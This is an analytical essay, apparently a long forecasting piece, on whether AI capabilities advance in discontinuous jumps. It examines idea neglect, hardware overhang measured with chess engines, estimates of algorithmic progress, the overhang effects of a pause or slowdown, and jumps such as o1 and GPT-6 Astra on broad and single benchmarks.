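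Christiano wondered why, if people can miss a great idea indefinitely, they wouldn't also miss the one that would lead to the most powerful AI. Large companies might then get there first by dull, gradual improvement. This is a good reply to anyone confident of a jump. When people neglect an idea, its potential can build up, but they are also less likely to find it before other methods make it unnecessary.

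Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about start-ups. Yudkowsky argued that if crowded fields leave few opportunities, small teams should hardly ever have beaten big corporations, yet in software they often did between 1980 and 2000. Christiano answered that such surprise successes account for a very small share of technological progress. A commenter added that start-up returns have to include the failures. If start-ups as a whole earned 100 per cent a year while the rest of the economy earned 5, investors would clearly be missing something, but an average of 10 per cent would look like an ordinary reward for risk.

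A deeper objection is that nobody has said where a field ends. When the Wright brothers began, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After any surprise, a defender of Christiano's view can define the field so narrowly that hardly anyone was working in it, which makes the theory compatible with every outcome and therefore unable to predict any.

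One answer is to choose the boundary in advance and expect more jumps in narrow fields than in broad ones. Jumps average out across a broad field unless one narrow field within it matters far more than the rest, as the Manhattan Project did within military technology.

The Atlantic crossing has the same ambiguity. Ocean liners were a crowded field and improved smoothly to the end, but the record jumped because a different field overtook them. Crowding therefore seems to make progress within each approach smoother, but a new approach can still cause a jump in the overall result. Christiano accepts that such takeovers happen all the time, but he expects people to see them coming, because the new approach usually attracts a lot of investment well before it overtakes the old one. He makes an exception for private projects, where a team may work for years before announcing anything, so only outsiders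 see a jump.

Crowding might also result from smooth progress rather than cause it. Ordinary researchers can make a living in a field that offers many small, profitable improvements, so they will join it, but most will stay away from a field that offers only a few large, difficult ones. Crowded fields would then have fewer jumps even if the crowd did nothing to prevent them, and the pattern wouldn't show that adding researchers to a jumpy field would make it smooth.

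One commenter tried to avoid selection bias by looking at the histories of fifty technologies, which he thought were a fairly random sample. He judged that 24 per cent of them plausibly had a big jump at some point. Another commenter argued that in several of these cases nobody had been trying hard to improve the thing that jumped. People began to use far more petroleum after about 1850, for instance, but few had been trying to maximise its use. Before the printing press, Europeans spent perhaps 25,000 person-years a year copying some 50,000 manuscripts, and presumably spent only a tiny fraction of that on finding a better method.

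The printing example is more telling because it shows that a large industry can do very little research, so the money at stake is a poor guide to how hard people are searching for improvements. But both commenters were judging quickly from histories they knew only slightly, and anyone who sorts cases after the fact can usually find a reason to call the area of a jump neglected.

### How long do ideas wait?

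Another approach is to ask how long ideas go undiscovered. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton, another sociologist, argued in 1961 that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries seem to have a single discoverer only because rivals gave up when they saw the result in print.

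The earlier model shows that the gap between independent discoveries of an idea is evidence about the delay before the first one. Suppose many people are searching separately, and together they find the idea at a rate of λ per year, so the first discovery takes 1/λ years on average. If the others don't hear about it, they keep searching at almost the same rate, and the second discovery comes about 1/λ years after the first. A typical gap of a year or two between independent discoveries would therefore suggest that the typical delay before the first discovery is also only a year or two.

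The gaps that historians can observe between independent discoveries are too short, because news of a discovery normally spreads within a few years, and after that nobody can make it independently. An idea that had been available for a century before anyone discovered it would hardly ever have a second discoverer.

Secrecy sometimes removes this problem. Public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate privately over a line that others are monitoring, was invented independently at least three times. British intelligence found it in the early 1970s and kept it secret, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised a cruder version, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published theirs in 1976. Diffie had been certain it was impossible, and kept working on it partly because he had heard that Merkle disagreed.

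The model also assumes that people search independently. If they all share a mistake, the rate of discovery may be close to zero for years and then rise for everyone at once when somebody corrects it. Several people could then make the same discovery within months, although it had been possible for decades. A cluster of discoveries shows that an obstacle has recently gone, but it could have been either a missing instrument or a false belief.

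Some inventions also seem to have come much later than they could have. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls these "ideas behind their time". The usual example is the bicycle. Its ancestor, a two-wheeled wooden machine that riders pushed along with their feet, appeared only in 1817, thousands of years after the wheel. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, concluded in 2019 that the right design was less obvious than it looks today, and that few people in earlier centuries could experiment with such things.

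If that is right, the bicycle came late mainly because too few people were trying to invent it, as one would expect if effort matters. Yet after centuries of delay, the first machine was only a small jump, and it had no pedals. A good bicycle also needed chains, bearings and air-filled tyres, which nobody could have bought in 1700. Most of the progress that seems in hindsight to have been available all along was not possible until other industries had made such parts available.

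## Does growing computing power make a late idea a bigger jump?

Ngo expected people to cite AI Impacts' evidence against him, and he gave a reason why AI might not resemble the other technologies. Engineers design most machines part by part, but a training algorithm fills in the details of a neural network, using computing power that gets exponentially cheaper. A bicycle workshop that overlooks the pedal for ten years still has much the same tools when someone thinks of it, while an AI company that overlooks an idea for that long has vastly more compute to use it with.

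Ngo therefore thought comparisons with technology in general were a little misleading. He would have preferred comparisons with fields in which one important input was becoming exponentially cheaper, such as those that rely on DNA sequencing. Every field depends in some way on the economy, which also grows exponentially, but he wanted cases where the dependence was as direct as AI's dependence on computing power.

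Ngo's argument requires more than cheaper compute. In the earlier model of delay with exponential growth, waiting enlarges a jump only if the idea helps big systems by a larger factor than small ones. Ngo guessed that compute and insights had gone from substitutes to complements. An expert's rule of thumb helps most when the computer is too slow to calculate the answer without it. By 2020 more researchers accepted what the computer scientist Rich Sutton calls the bitter lesson, that general methods which exploit more compute end up beating hand-built expertise. New ideas then became ways to use compute rather than substitutes for it. Ngo offered no measurements, but others have made some for chess and language models.

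### A modern chess program on an old computer

Chess is suited to measuring the overhang because players and programs have Elo ratings, which measure strength from game results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent of the points. The LessWrong user hippke tried to find out how well a recent chess program would have played on the computers people owned decades earlier, publishing a first measurement in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) and a more careful one in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021).

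The program was Stockfish 8, from 2016. At its reference speed it examines about 17.5 million positions per move, and a public rating list gives it 3,302 points. Hippke had it play a match against a copy of itself with half the thinking time, and used the score to work out how many points the halving cost. Twelve halvings in a row gave a rating for each speed. These are some of them:

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
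|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 136,500 | 2,977 |
| 68,300 | 2,802 |
| 17,100 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

The first four halvings cost 97 points between them, and the last four cost 899.

Hippke then matched the speeds to home computers of different years. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was rated about 2,860 in 1997, when he lost to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 special chess chips. Stockfish 8 would have reached his level on a home computer from that year. The programs of the day reached it on home computers only around 2006. For about nine years, home computers were fast enough to play as well as Kasparov, but nobody had written a program that could do it on them.

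The 2020 estimate put Kasparov's level within reach of a 486 processor from 1994, a larger gap that hippke later described as more like 15 years. That estimate inferred chess speed from general processor ratings, while the later one used measurements of Stockfish itself. Hippke still allows for an error of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years. By the post's own benchmarks, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 would examine about 140,000 positions in the 22.5 seconds of an average move, enough to beat Kasparov.

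The tests assumed more memory than old machines had, which could overstate how well Stockfish would have played on them. But Stockfish's programmers never tuned it for those machines, and could probably have made it faster if they had. The result also may not apply to neural networks. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach 3,000 points on a slow machine, and some networks wouldn't run on old computers at all.

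It's also doubtful that anyone could have written Stockfish 8 in 1997, even though the hardware of the time could have run it. Its developers test each change by having the program play thousands of fast games, and 1997 computers would have played far fewer in the same time.

Despite this overhang, the record for home programs rose along a fairly straight line, from 1,631 points in 1984 to better than any human by about 2005. (A commenter noticed a bump from 2008, when a program called Rybka led the list, but hippke thought it was peculiar to that list.) Programmers found the missing ideas a few at a time and used up the overhang in small steps. If somebody had found all of them in 1997, home programs would have jumped by about nine years of progress, just short of AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

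Chess also gives Ngo's guess a little support. Stockfish's lead over the programs of the 1980s shrinks on the very slow machines of that decade, because those machines can't do much with any algorithm. Better algorithms therefore made a bigger difference as computers got faster, at least while computers were still slow.

### An old chess program on a new computer

Christiano asked for the reverse experiment, and hippke tried it in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, played 1,000 games against a current version of Stockfish on a modern machine and lost them all. New hardware didn't make the old program competitive, but the result doesn't show how far behind it was, because one can't calculate a rating difference when one side never scores.

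A comparison over a shorter period worked better. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home processors became about eight times faster over those years. When hippke gave the old version eight times the compute, it closed between 30 and 50 per cent of the gap, depending on the rating list. So better algorithms contributed at least half of the progress. The tests used fast games of 30 seconds or less, and hippke only assumed that longer games would give the same result.

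A factor of 32 in eight years is about 54 per cent a year. The computers that ran Stockfish 3 in 2013 already allowed much better play, but each new version closed a little of the gap.

### Does the transformer help large models more?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test of Ngo's guess for language models. An earlier analysis, led by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out which algorithms were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each,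 and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

Much of the missing factor seems to depend on scale. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes. LSTMs, the usual networks for text before 2017, read one word at a time, while transformers, which replaced them, can look at all the words in a passage at once. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating these results to 2023 training budgets gives a factor of 352 for the switch to early transformers. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text, gives another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the improvement the researchers could reconstruct. The architectural changes since 2017 help small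 and large models about equally.

So the transformer and compute are complements, as Ngo suspected. The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much a delay would have mattered. As training budgets grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, the number of times more compute an LSTM would need to match the latest transformer grows by about 63 per cent a year. Suppose researchers had found the transformer one year later, and budgets had grown just as fast without it. The jump would have been larger by a factor of 1.63, and in years of growth in compute this adds

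ln 1.63 ÷ ln 4.1 ≈ 0.35 years

Delaying the transformer by six years would have made the jump about two years bigger. That is a third of a year for each year of delay, compared with a full year in the kitchen that gains one oven a year and nothing in the kitchen that doubles its ovens. Even a third of a year is probably too high, because companies would have been unlikely to raise their budgets as fast for LSTMs, which gave them less in return.

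*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay by Ho, points out that the extrapolation runs five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, and the LSTM runs were smaller still. None of the models had more than 29 million parameters, and LSTMs might do better if people had spent as many years learning how to train large ones. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference in scaling by 25 per cent either way, the two changes still accounted for most of the progress.

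Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar view by reviewing published models and running some tests on a network of 165 million parameters. Three improvements that help at any size gave a combined factor of about 3.5, while the transformer gives 10 to 50 at large scale. He concludes that "hardware and algorithms are complements", though he relied partly on the literature to decide which ideas need scale.

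### When an early idea has to wait for compute

Complements don't always produce the overhang that Ngo describes. If an idea is worth little on small systems, people can find it early and have no good reason to use it. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to reduce the memory a transformer needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, for which memory wasn't a serious constraint. It became important only as models grew. Epoch AI suggests that training models to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, although it matters a lot for models on the scale of GPT-4.

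In these cases, no potential goes unused until the compute arrives, so progress can stay smooth if somebody remembers the idea then. The jump Ngo worries about requires an idea that is worth more at scale and that goes unnoticed for years after people have enough compute to use it. That could happen because researchers run most of their experiments on small models, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that an idea that looks modest, or even harmful, in a small experiment may be excellent in a large one.

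The transformer may also be unusual. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares two recent families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, by the length of the tasks they can complete. Extra compute increased that length at about the same rate in both families, although they use different algorithms. This fits the finding that changes since 2017 have mostly given the same proportional gain at every size. Finding an idea of that kind later doesn't make the jump bigger.

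### Better data may be a substitute

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from better training data, not from algorithms in the strict sense. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter the pages heavily and add text generated by other models.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this on a small scale. They took a published method and a published text dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. The newest data cut the compute needed for a given score on a set of fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, and the newest method cut it by 3.7. Together they cut it by about 15, well short of the 44 that multiplying the two would give. Gundlach and colleagues similarly got a factor of 7.9 from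 combining algorithmic improvements, where multiplication predicted 21.7. To some extent, then, good ideas substitute for one another, and the last idea in a backlog may add less than it would have alone.

Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of data matters less for big models, because bad data uses up a small model's limited capacity, while a big model can take in nearly everything and sort the good from the bad. If they are right, better filtering is a substitute for compute, and discovering it late makes a smaller jump than discovering it early. They also think that work on models has mattered less for efficiency than for making large training runs possible, since big networks used to become unstable or run out of memory. That would make it a strong complement to compute. Ngo may therefore be right about one kind of work and wrong about the other, but Patel and Han's own runs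 were too small to test either idea.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates of algorithmic progress give the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls each year. They range widely.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine 38 tests into one scale of capability. Shah is one of the authors. They model a system's capability *C* as

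*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimate *k* from three families of Llama models, each trained in one way at several sizes, and get an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rises by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. However, the three families taken separately give 5, 4 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty is from 1 to 50.

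*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI. For each of several levels of ability, its author, Aaron Scher, listed the models that successively reached that level with the least compute, and fitted a line. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave about 60. His overall guess is 20, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

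| Source | Fall in compute needed, per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Small training runs, 2019–2025, public data and methods |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Reconstructed from individual algorithms, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | Leading models on combined tests |
| Epoch AI | 10× | Ho's best guess, all stages of training |
| MIRI | 16–60× | Catching up with a level already reached, 2023–2025 |

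The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly the computing power needed to repeat an existing result falls. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is possible and can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. Developers at the frontier have no better model to copy. Their rate of progress is probably lower, and it is the relevant one for a jump in the best available AI.

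Shah criticised Scher's method in the comments because it produced yearly rates from about 2 to 30,000 for different levels of ability. He first attributed the high average to two inefficient models, but withdrew the claim when Scher reran the analysis without them and still got 44. Shah still thought the figure was too high, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, and newer models use extra compute when they answer instead of during training. But he agreed that the older estimate of about 3 a year is too low for catch-up. Scher predicted that the compute needed for one particular level of ability would fall by a factor of 20 in a year, and Shah predicted a factor of about 13.

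The rate from Gundlach and colleagues allows for ideas that help more at larger scales. The other rates either assume that an idea improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale or leave the question open. Transformers with a standard improvement seem to get 63 per cent more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but against ordinary transformers they are always twice as efficient, so that gain doesn't increase over time. Much of what looks like a steady flow of discoveries may therefore be one discovery whose benefit increases with compute budgets each year. At very small compute budgets, algorithms may have improved only twentyfold in a decade, less than hardware did.

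A rate of ten a year would still mean AI developers always have a large overhang. Next year's methods would run on this year's machines, just as Stockfish 8 would have run on a computer from 1997. But developers would also use up the backlog quickly at that rate, and we can infer little from it about whether they would do so in large steps or small ones.

### Would a pause build up an overhang?

Hardware overhangs can also arise without anyone overlooking anything. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the whole AI boom as the release of one. Before ChatGPT came out in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and people had digitised vast amounts of text. Companies then used both for AI, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

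Many people fear that a pause in AI development would create another overhang, because chips would keep accumulating while governments forbade larger training runs. Suppose the compute available for training grows 4.1-fold a year, as budgets have. After a two-year pause, a company could train a model with 17 times as much compute as its last one. If research on algorithms continues and halves the compute needed each year, the effective increase is 67-fold.

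According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, the danger depends on whether capabilities catch up after the pause with where they would have been, or only resume their old rate of growth. If they catch up at once, safety researchers would have to deal with two years' worth of new abilities in a few months, even though this wouldn't be a discontinuity by AI Impacts' own measure, which subtracts the two years that passed. If growth merely resumes, the pause has gained two years without making later progress faster.

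Some ideas only work in large runs, which is a reason to expect something in between. Researchers can't easily find or test these ideas while large runs are illegal, so they would come out of the pause with plenty of chips but without some of the knowledge needed to use them. They would have to learn it as they scaled up.

A common reply to the fear is that chip production would slow down too, but wider use of AI may well be enough to keep the factories busy. The asset manager Invesco, in *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, expected a deliberate slowdown to threaten the demand for compute that comes from building better models, while demand from wider use would continue. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. According to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, the price of renting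 one of Nvidia's H100 chips, launched in 2022, rose by about 30 per cent in the six months to May 2026. If a pause freed chips from training, their owners would immediately put them to other uses, and could move them back just as fast.

Supply also reacts slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and the largest data centres can take four or five. Even if investors lost interest on the first day of a pause, the chips they had already paid for would keep arriving for quite some time. The reply is therefore weak for a one-year pause but stronger for a five-year pause.

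Past technologies are a weak guide to this question. AI Impacts found no overhangs of this kind in other technologies, but a reader objected that most technologies stop improving when people stop working on them, whereas compute gets cheaper whether or not anyone trains large AI models. One possible case, raised in the comments on the same study, is the American navy between the world wars, when treaties limited the building of warships. Total tonnage seemed to catch up in a burst there and perhaps in Italy, but not in the other great powers.

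Others accept that an overhang would build up but think the extra time for safety research is worth it. A commenter on *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* argued that hardly anyone has worked on the theory of how to make AI safe, so researchers could get a lot done without stronger models. If they turn out to need stronger models, governments can end the pause and let capabilities rise slowly. This is a better answer to the overhang argument than the one about chips, because a rule that stops companies from scaling up can also limit how fast they scale up afterwards. It assumes governments could still enforce the limit when companies were ready to make 17-fold leaps and rivals abroad might do so first.

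### Pacing the frontier

The question became practical in late July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the statement's aim as being able to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they turned to the government because no company thinks it can slow down alone.

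Most of the signatories seem to have wanted a slowdown rather than a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that Dean Ball, who signed, said he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". An overhang is the difference between what companies are allowed to do and what they could do, so it can also build up during a slowdown, though more slowly than during a pause.

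The detailed proposals would keep the chips in use. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary ban on improving the most advanced models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing ones. In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed a milder rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies could use no more than 15 per cent of their compute for research on new capabilities. They would disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check. Larsen and Dean estimate very roughly that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent a disaster, and want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting.

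The cap would leave an overhang of a fairly definite size. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research. If the cap cut that share to 15 per cent and then lapsed, the company could increase its research compute a little more than fourfold, about as much as training budgets have grown in a single year. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than one might expect. By the same reasoning, getting that compute back would advance them less than one might fear.

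## Has AI progress since 2012 come in jumps?

If Ngo's argument is right, important ideas in AI should have gone unused for years and then produced a jump when somebody tried them. We can test this by asking whether each of the main ideas behind today's systems caused a jump on a broad measure of ability, and whether researchers could have used it much earlier.

### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

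Ngo himself cites the field's best-known oversight, its neglect of neural networks. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that a network with a single layer of adjustable connections can't compute some very simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on. Networks with more layers can, but nobody had a good way to train them, and most researchers lost interest. Paul Werbos described a method in his 1974 doctoral thesis, now called backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Few people used it until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it in 1986.

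That is a delay of twelve years for an idea already in writing, three times as long as physicists took to accept Noddack's suggestion about uranium. But 1986 brought no large jump in what computers could do. Small networks learned to read handwritten digits within a few years, and banks later used them to read cheques, but other methods did about as well on most tasks.

Earlier computers were too slow or too expensive to train AlexNet, the network that changed most researchers' minds about neural networks in 2012. Training it took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, could do at most about 160 million a second, so it would have needed about a century. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 could in principle have finished in about a week, but it cost tens of millions of dollars. In 2012, two graphics chips made for video games trained AlexNet in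 five or six days.

AlexNet also needed ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers released only in 2009. By 2011 a Swiss group was already winning smaller contests with similar networks on graphics chips. So probably two or three years of the delay were avoidable, although researchers had known the main idea for more than twenty years. If they had never lost faith in neural networks, they might have collected the photographs sooner, but they couldn't have made the chips cheaper.

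### How big a jump was AlexNet?

In the annual ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories, with five guesses for each photograph. The best program missed the right answer for 28.2 per cent of photographs in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012, AlexNet missed it for 15.3 per cent, while the runner-up missed it for 26.2 per cent.

At the earlier rate of improvement, 2.4 points a year, the error rate would have been 23.4 per cent in 2012. AlexNet beat that by 8.1 points, or 3.4 years of progress. Measured in ratios, the jump was about five years of progress. Both estimates are very rough because the trend has only two data points. Grace lists AlexNet among the cases where AI Impacts found no robust discontinuity.

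The progress after AlexNet mattered more than the jump itself. By 2015 the best error rate was 3.6 per cent, less than a quarter of AlexNet's. Progress sped up after the jump, a pattern AI Impacts also noticed in other technologies.

### The transformer and step-by-step prompting

The transformer produced an even smaller jump when it appeared in 2017. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, it beat the best earlier systems by about two points, no more than the field had been gaining in a year. Its main ingredient, a way for a network to pick out the relevant words in a passage, had been introduced only three years earlier, in 2014. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with model size, so its effect on measured progress appeared gradually as companies trained bigger models.

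Step-by-step prompting looks more like an overhang. In 2022 researchers at Google showed that a language model does much better on arithmetic problems if the examples in its prompt include the working as well as the answer. The score of PaLM, Google's largest model at the time, rose from 18 to 57 per cent on a set of primary-school word problems without any retraining. The model already had the ability. Users of GPT-3 had noticed the trick in 2020, soon after GPT-3 came out.

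This was a very large gain for a single model, but it hardly moved the record on those problems, because an earlier system that OpenAI had trained specially for them had already reached 55 per cent. The specialised training and the prompt were substitutes, much like penicillin and the older treatments for syphilis. The prompt also did little or nothing for small models, so nobody could have benefited from it much before GPT-3, and it was discovered at most about two years later than it could have been useful.

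### Would reasoning training have worked on older models?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. These write out a long chain of working before they answer. They learn to do this well through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Reasoning models are a better candidate than prompting for a jump on a broad measure.

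Developers had enough computing power for reasoning training well before 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in total, with only about 15 per cent used for reasoning training. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about five times as many operations as the whole of R1.

It is harder to say whether the older models would have responded. In 2022, researchers tried something similar on GPT-J, a small open model from 2021. They had it write out solutions, kept the ones that reached the right answer, trained it on those and repeated the process. On the same primary-school problems, it then scored about 11 per cent, compared with 6 per cent when they trained it on the answers alone. The method worked, but the model was too weak to gain much from it.

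A Stanford group compared two small models of the same size from the autumn of 2024. Alibaba's Qwen improved a great deal with reinforcement learning on a number puzzle, while Meta's Llama soon levelled off. The difference was that Qwen already tended to check its work and go back when it got stuck. After the researchers trained Llama on examples of those habits, reinforcement learning improved it about as much as it had improved Qwen. So a model needs some useful habits to start from, but a team that knew which were missing could add them fairly easily.

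All this suggests that reasoning training would have done little for the models of 2021 but might well have worked on GPT-4. The best test would be to apply today's methods to the original GPT-4, but only OpenAI could do that. If reasoning training would have worked on GPT-4, it went unused for about a year and a half after the model's release, or two years after OpenAI finished training it.

### Measuring the jump on a broad index

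The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best available record of general AI ability. Epoch AI developed it from the "Rosetta Stone" method of combining tests, using nearly 40 benchmarks. On its scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150.

According to Epoch AI's figures of September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record until 12 September 2024, when o1-preview scored 135.8 and o1-mini 136.6. The previous record had taken fifteen months to rise by 3.8 points, a rate of 3.0 a year. At that rate it would have reached 130.7 by the day of OpenAI's release. The excess is 5.9 points, so the size of the jump is

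(136.6 − 130.7) ÷ 3.0 ≈ 2.0 years

As with the water pumps in the first section, the answer depends on the trend one starts from:

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Expected on 12 September 2024 | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 130.7 | 2.0 years |
| Leading non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 132.6 | 0.6 years |
| Epoch's rate before April 2024, with data from 2021 | 8.3 | 131.9 | 0.6 years |

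The middle row uses some models that came out after o1, so nobody could have drawn that line at the time. The first row depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which could plausibly be between 121 and 130. If it were 121, the earlier trend would be steeper and the jump would shrink to about eight months.

The jump also looked smaller because OpenAI released a preview first. The full version of o1 came out in December and scored 142.7. Without the preview, it would have been 3.7 years ahead of the trend in the first row.

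None of these figures is close to AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. On the slowest trend, o1-mini would have needed a score of about 161 to count as even a moderate discontinuity. GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model to reach that score, in April 2026.

Comparing pairs of models that differ mainly in their reasoning training gives a similar result. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it had released less than a month earlier. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of the same Qwen model, and the one that reasons at length scores 5.7 points more than the other. Scores had previously risen by 6.4 points a year, so in both cases the gain from reasoning training equals about a year of earlier progress.

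### When did progress speed up?

The index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, more than twice as fast as before. By June 2026 the record was about 18 points above the old trend line. The jump from that line to the new one in September 2024 accounts for roughly a quarter of this difference, so most of the effect of reasoning training came from the faster growth that followed.

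Reasoning training may not have caused the speed-up. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data to December 2025, found that the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024, five months before o1's release. The 90 per cent range for the date of the change, March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before that release.

That date could still reflect a jump in September 2024, because the analysis fitted two straight lines and required them to meet, so it could not represent a jump. If the record did jump in September, the steeper line would have to start earlier to reach the higher level in time. Epoch's later figures, which allow a gap between the lines, provide a check. On 12 September 2024 the two lines are 4.7 points apart and their slopes differ by 7.8 points a year, so if extended backwards they meet 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. This method would therefore report a September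 jump as a bend in the spring or earlier.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted data that hadn't been used to fit it. On three of four measures (the Epoch Capabilities Index, a collection of mathematics tests, and the length of software tasks that models can complete), two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. There was a one-off jump between the lines, and the line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as the other. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't rule out a steady acceleration without a jump.

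The fourth measure, a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In it, a model gets five attempts to submit working code for an unusual problem and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions, but admits that it had only about a year of earlier data to compare. It also warns that the other three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. Progress may have sped up less in work that is harder to check.

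### Why single tests jump

ARC-AGI-3 gives a very different impression from the index. It consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the non-profit ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

ARC Prize describes Astra as a "noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". But Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that it scored 166 on Epoch's index, within a point of the trend since 2024. The news site TNW, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced, on another broad index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

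Here are some of the models that led up to it (Astra's index score comes from a slightly later edition, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 162):

| Model, 2026 | Epoch's index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | 159 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 161 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 162 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 166 | 62.7% |

A formula that Epoch AI uses to combine tests helps to explain the difference. It gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

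chance = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose *a* is 1, all the questions in a test are equally hard, and ability rises by two units a year, from five below the difficulty to five above it. The yearly scores are then 1, 5, 27, 73, 95 and 99 per cent. Ability rises by the same amount every year, but nearly half of the whole gain in the score comes in one of them.

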